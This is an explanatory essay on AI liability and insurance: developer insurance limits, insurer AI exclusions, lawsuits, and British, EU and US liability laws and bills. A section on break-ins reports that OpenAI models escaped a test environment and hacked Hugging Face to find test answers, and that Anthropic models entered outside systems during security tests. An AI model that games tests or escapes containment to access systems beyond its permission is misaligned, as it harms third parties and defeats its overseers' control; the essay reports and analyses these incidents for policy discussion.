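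*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists other legal risks in the filing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded information from Anthropic. The company had also promised to cover some legal claims against others without a limit, and insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive.

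Allen reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can make sure that a company sets money aside. But the money is the company's own, so victims of a very large disaster would collect little more than they would without the captive.

### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Businesses that use AI may lose cover they had taken for granted. A standard clause that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that applied to exclude AI in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

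Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to remove cover. However, insurers with permission to exclude AI may still choose not to. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it.

Allen also cites a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is excluded in 90, limited in 9 and available in 13. These counts make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Injuries and property damage caused by faulty AI are still insurable under general and product liability policies. But some of the other risks are not covered by any ordinary policy.

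These exclusions could discourage safer AI even if courts treated it fairly. Suppose an accountant's insurer covers mistakes by human staff but not by software. The staff's mistakes cost clients an average of $50,000 a year, and the software's would cost $10,000. The accountant pays a predictable premium to cover the staff's mistakes, but a single $2 million claim over the software could close the firm. The accountant might reasonably keep the staff, even though clients would lose less with the software.

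It is unclear how often this happens. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. That shows demand for insurance, but not that companies without it have stopped using AI.

Developers' contracts leave their customers with more of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a company that pays $20,000 a year has to compensate someone for $5 million of harm caused by the model, it can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. Allen notes that the large developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, which they cover for their customers. An injured stranger has not agreed to these terms, so they can still try to sue the developer directly. But if they sue only the customer,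 OpenAI bears almost none of the cost, and a small customer may be unable to pay.

### New policies for AI

Specialist insurers have started to provide the missing cover. Munich Re pays customers if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for problems such as invented facts and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million.

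Insurers keep the limits low partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $25 million limit on each, and each policy has a 1-in-100 chance of a full claim every year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $250 million. If one flaw that appears about once a century triggers claims on all 1,000 policies, the average cost is still $250 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $25 billion at once.

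Insurers also have little experience on which to base their prices. Allen's examples of losses from false AI content range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a customer, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who faked videos of its executives.

Older policies may cover many AI losses because they don't mention AI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in this "silent" cover, which insurers had mostly not priced. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of an effort to sell new policies. AIUC does sell such policies, though researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also worked on its report.

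The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unfounded. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Schwarcz and Wolff found that even then, cyber insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

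Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary business losses, but their argument is much weaker for a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Lawsuits against developers

The largest settlement Allen mentions is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025 for downloading pirated copies of their books. Allen writes that the money comes from Anthropic's own funds, while Sellers reports only that insurance did not pay for all of it. The settlement covered about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was deliberate, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic $72 billion.

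The case shows that an AI developer will pay a large sum to avoid a ruinous one. But copyright awards do not have to match the harm, and nobody was injured. The settlement changed Anthropic's conduct only to a limited extent. The company agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it had no reason from the settlement to stop training models on lawfully bought books, which the judge had already ruled legal.

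Injury suits bear more directly on safety. Allen's September 2026 list of suits against OpenAI included the one the Raine family filed in August 2025 over their son's suicide. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November 2025, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families. These included the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The companies did not disclose the settlement terms.

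Both chatbot companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped children from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The prospect of damages may have contributed, but so may bad publicity and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots and children, which opened that September.

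Allen cites data showing that the total number of lawsuits involving generative AI filed in the United States rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. The number of AI users also grew enormously over that period, so the increase does not mean that the products became more dangerous.

### Break-ins by AI models

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The models did not touch customer data, but Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion that had lasted about four days. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power to help defend others. According to Allen, OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

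According to Nolan, Anthropic has also disclosed that its models entered outside companies' systems during security tests. These incidents did limited damage, so ordinary compensation would be small, even if they were the kind of near miss for which Weil would make developers pay much more.

OpenAI said in November that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The change is weak evidence that the threat of damages works, because OpenAI had other reasons to prevent another escape, which could have hurt its reputation, led to new regulation or caused serious harm.

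The developers could have paid every claim described here, including the $100 million that Hugging Face requested. Their responses are therefore evidence of how companies behave when they can pay, but not of how much care they take to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they own.

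## Laws and bills that change who pays

In Britain, a cyclist disabled by a careless driver can normally collect the whole $5 million, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires motorists to carry unlimited cover for deaths and injuries. If the driver is uninsured, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the victim. British drivers therefore lack much of the price advantage that American drivers get from small policies.

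### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

When a car causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes its insurer pay the victim first. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer's liability for injuries is unlimited.

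The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system, which the government planned to have fully working in the second half of 2027. The company behind a self-driving car must show that it is in good financial standing and that the car can drive safely and legally. The government must set safety principles intended to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act also makes it a crime to market ordinary driver assistance as self-driving, or to withhold safety information from the regulator, which gives companies a reason not to hide near misses.

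Under British law, a careful human driver still owes nothing for an unavoidable accident, whereas the insurer of a driverless car pays even if nobody was at fault. In the earlier per-mile example, suppose human drivers were at fault for 8 of the 10 cents of harm. With full insurance, driving would cost them 68 cents a mile, compared with 65 cents for the machine, so people would choose the machine. Under the American assumptions, the human driver was a cent cheaper.

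British companies also have less reason to fear huge awards, because judges rather than juries set damages for injuries and rarely add punitive damages. The two acts apply only to vehicles, so they don't cover other kinds of AI catastrophe.

### Judging a machine by a human standard

The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a more direct remedy for overdeterrence in his 2018 article *The Reasonable Computer*. If a supplier could show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts would judge the machine's accidents under negligence instead of strict liability. They would ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did, and would not examine the machine's design.

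Suppose the driverless car causes 2 cents of harm a mile, and 1.5 cents of that comes from crashes a careful person would also have had. The company would pay only the other half a cent. Its price would fall from 65 to 63.5 cents, just below the human driver's 64.

The drawback is that the company would save no money by preventing crashes that a careful person could not avoid. With better sensors, for example, machines may eventually prevent most of these crashes. Abbott expects negligence to keep rewarding safety improvements, but it would reward only those that prevent substandard driving. Victims of crashes that a careful person could not avoid would also get nothing from the company.

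A common standard might not produce equal treatment either. When Rachlinski and Wistrich presented judges with the same crash, the judges assigned more fault to the machine than to the human driver.

Once machines are safer than people, Abbott would have courts judge people by what a machine would have done. A driver who failed to see a pedestrian in the dark could be liable because a driverless car would have stopped. This would increase what human drivers owe, but a driver with a $25,000 policy could not pay much more than now. The second stage would therefore need larger compulsory insurance policies to have its full effect.

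### Linking liability to premarket testing

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, proposes that manufacturers test driverless cars extensively before selling them. If the cars have at most half as many crashes as conventional cars, he argues, courts should accept that the system is reasonably safe, which would settle much of the argument over the car's design. The manufacturer would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk by publishing what a year's insurance for the car should cost.

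The manufacturer would then owe nothing when a properly working car failed to avoid a crash. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, such as a programming error or a broken sensor, and generally for crashes caused by hackers. Geistfeld wants federal regulators to adopt the testing and disclosure requirements so that manufacturers would not have to meet 50 different state standards.

Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes would pass easily. A test based on deaths would take much longer. To be 95% confident that it had halved the American rate of one death per 86 million miles, a company would have to drive about 515 million miles without a death, nearly twice as far as Waymo has driven.

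A pass mark also gives a company less reason to improve once it has passed. Geistfeld answers that buyers would see the published premium and prefer a car that cost less to insure. This works best for harm whose cost is included in a premium that buyers have to pay. A software update could also make the car more dangerous after the test, so approval would have to depend on continuing results.

The same approach would not work for disasters, because a developer can't run a model for thousands of years to check whether it causes a catastrophe less than once a millennium.

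### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts are still working out whether to do the same. Under the directive, someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one, as long as the victim shows that it is likely. A company is also responsible for defects that it introduces through updates. Free open-source software is exempt unless its developer supplies it commercially.

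These rules make suing the maker of a machine easier without changing what a human competitor owes. They disadvantage driverless cars less than they would in America, because EU law requires drivers' insurance to cover at least €1.3 million per injured person or €6.45 million per accident. The disadvantage could be larger in jobs where people carry little or no insurance.

The directive drops a provision that let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million. This is an improvement because one flaw can affect every copy of a model. But the directive does not require insurance, so a company may still owe more than it can pay. Countries may use a compensation fund for victims if the liable companies are insolvent, but they do not have to set one up.

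The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it would exclude much of the cost of a cyberattack on a payments system. A maker can also usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could excuse the new kinds of failure that make frontier AI dangerous.

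The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people sue for negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's carelessness had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, objected. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product directive doesn't cover. The proposal would not have solved the problem of insolvent developers, because the Commission had put off deciding whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance.

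### The AI LEAD Act

In 2025, U.S. senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create federal product liability for AI. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken all possible care. The sponsors argue that predictable liability would encourage both safety and innovation.

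The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could cover cyberattack losses that ordinary tort law and the European directive leave out.

It also lets a court make the deployer (the business or person using the AI system, or offering it to others) pay what an insolvent developer would have owed. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a start-up worth $2 million, and a defect does $50 million of harm. If the start-up goes bankrupt before the victims sue, they could collect the $50 million from the hospital. Hospitals would then have a reason to check a supplier's finances and safety record before buying. Under Hay and Spier's rule, by contrast, the manufacturer pays what the user cannot.

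Moving liability to a deployer helps only if the deployer can pay, and hardly any business could add much to what a developer would pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The bill does not require insurance that would provide more money.

Another provision would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A business could use it to challenge terms like OpenAI's, which cap the company's liability to a customer at a year's fees. Developers would then bear more of the cost of failures they are better placed to prevent.

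The bill does little to help machines that are safer than humans. To prove that a design is defective, a victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A driverless car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still be found defective, because it is compared with a better machine. This gives its maker a good reason to improve it but leaves the human driver's costs unchanged.

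Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Courts have begun to move in the same direction. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a court allowed Sewell Setzer's mother to proceed with a product liability claim against Character.AI.

### When an AI agent does something no person intended

The break-ins of summer 2026 exposed a different gap in American law. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when a model acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Gabriel Weil's warning that the law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A solvent developer can pay nothing if no legal rule covers what its model did.

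*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill about such incidents at the end of September 2026. Stanciuc describes it as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering "reckless" design by developers and reckless deployment by users. These are different standards, and recklessness is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

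Hawley also wants to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users whose agents commit crimes. A fine, like damages, works poorly against a company that cannot pay, but a prison sentence does not depend on assets. Criminal law could therefore punish a user with no money, or an executive of a developer facing bankruptcy, if prosecutors could prove what that person knew.

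On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. At Hawley's hearing a week earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had recommended strict liability for developers, though he also thought existing tort law could adapt to AI.

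Strict liability would give developers a reason both to test agents and to limit how widely they deploy them. But it could also penalise the developer of an agent that is safer than a person. If a careful bookkeeper's unavoidable mistakes cost outsiders $1,000 a year and an AI agent's cost them $400, the bookkeeper would owe nothing, while the developer would owe $400. The same combination of rules kept the safer car off the market in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

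*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. The 2025 Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable to bystanders when a model does something that would count as negligence or a deliberate wrong in a person, and its user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The developer would have to pay however careful it had been. But a model that behaved as well as a careful person would create no liability, so this rule avoids the problem in the bookkeeping example. The bill uses Abbott's human standard to close a gap in the law.

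California made a smaller change with AB 316, which since January 2026 has prevented companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously. Supporters told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that companies should not be able to blame the AI. The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet called the bill premature and said it would stifle innovation. Victims still have to prove negligence or a defect under the law.

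### Illinois's proposed exemption for the largest harms

One Illinois bill would have made developers less liable for larger harms. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, and Cutinello describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol before release.

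A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The exemption was therefore narrower than some news reports suggested. If a criminal had directed a model to attack a power grid, for example, the developer would probably still have been liable.

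Suppose a model attacks the grid on its own, killing nobody, and a court finds that its developer was careless but not reckless. A developer with $500 billion would pay:

| Property damage | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
| $50bn | $50bn | $0 |
| $500bn | $500bn | $0 |
| $10tn | $500bn | $0 |

The exemption is most harmful in the middle rows. The developer could pay in full for a $50 billion disaster, so the bill would have removed liability where it could work well. For a $10 trillion disaster, the developer's limited assets already weaken its incentive to prevent it. The bill would also have given a developer whose model was about to cause $900 million of damage a perverse reason to prefer that the damage reach $1 billion.

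Like Geistfeld's proposal, SB 3444 traded safety work for protection from lawsuits. But Geistfeld's proposal requires a manufacturer to show that its car is much safer than the alternative. SB 3444 required a developer to describe its tests and risk thresholds, but set no required level of safety. A developer that had already evaluated a similar model could skip the new documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks.

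Munis reports that OpenAI told WIRED the approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that the bill set a very low bar for AI companies, because courts do not usually require proof of intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) cites Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as reported did not mention what companies would have to do in return, so the poll is a poor guide to opinion on the bill's actual terms.

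In May, OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support the exemption. It said it had backed the bill because it would contribute to a consistent national approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement, as Miller reports. The bill missed its deadline and went back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

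OpenAI and Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois. The governor signed it on July 6. It will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent. These requirements begin in January 2027, although many of the law's provisions start only in 2028. The Legal Examiner points out that the law doesn't give injured people a right to sue. The audits and reports could still provide evidence for negligence claims under existing law.

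### Strict liability for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) takes the opposite approach to SB 3444. It is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and any state legislature could adopt it. The bill would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect.

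Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, if one frontier developer built on another's model, victims could collect the whole award from either, and the two would then split the cost by how much each had contributed. A developer that let anyone download its model would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it. That would reduce the incentive Ramakrishnan identified to release a model openly so that nobody can trace the harm. The proposal would exempt businesses and people who only use or distribute the models.

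Its case for the exemption is that a catastrophe could be too large for a victim or deployer to absorb or insure. That is true, but a $10 trillion disaster would also be too large for the developer. The model bill would help most with disasters costing between $1 billion and a few hundred billion dollars, the range that SB 3444 would have exempted. Above that, strict liability would mainly make it easier for victims to win damages that the developer couldn't pay.

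### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on liability to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, who formerly led White House work on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the president's AI task force has told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

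The policy makes some sense for harms that developers can afford, because it lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. But it depends on courts holding them liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. Under existing law, a developer might therefore avoid paying even for harm it could easily afford.

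Officials and legislators also disagree about who should be liable for misuse. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Under this framework, if a terrorist with no assets used a model to make a weapon, victims would have nobody to collect from. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would instead give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

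Other drafts rely on stopping a dangerous model before it causes harm. Anthropic's would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the draft would also require testing and independent evaluation, and mentions no change to liability.

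Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would give developers a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. If that included state rules on damages, and victims had no way to sue under the federal duty, developers could end up with less liability than before.

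A power to block releases works even against a developer that could never pay for a disaster. But officials have to recognise the danger in time, and Anthropic's requirement that the risk be imminent could make that harder.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan bills on independent testing and liability after they take over in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto the bills.

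The table compares the main rules and proposals. "Up to assets" means a developer would pay for a catastrophe only until its money ran out.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it stop safer AI from being overcharged? | Does it make developers bear catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British vehicle acts | Insurance rule in force; licensing planned for 2027 | Mostly, alongside unlimited injury cover for drivers | No, vehicles only |
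| Abbott's human standard | Academic proposal | Yes, but rewards some improvements too little | No |
| Geistfeld's premarket testing | Academic proposal | Yes, for cars that pass | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | No | Up to assets, for injuries and some property |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | No | Up to assets, plus those of some deployers |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Not passed | No | Up to assets, for hacking; criminal penalties might add to this |
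| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | No, and could make it worse | Up to assets |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled | No, ordinary accidents unaffected | No, it removes most of the existing liability |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | No | No, but it requires audits |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template for states | No | Up to assets |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in Congress | No | No, but the government could block a model |
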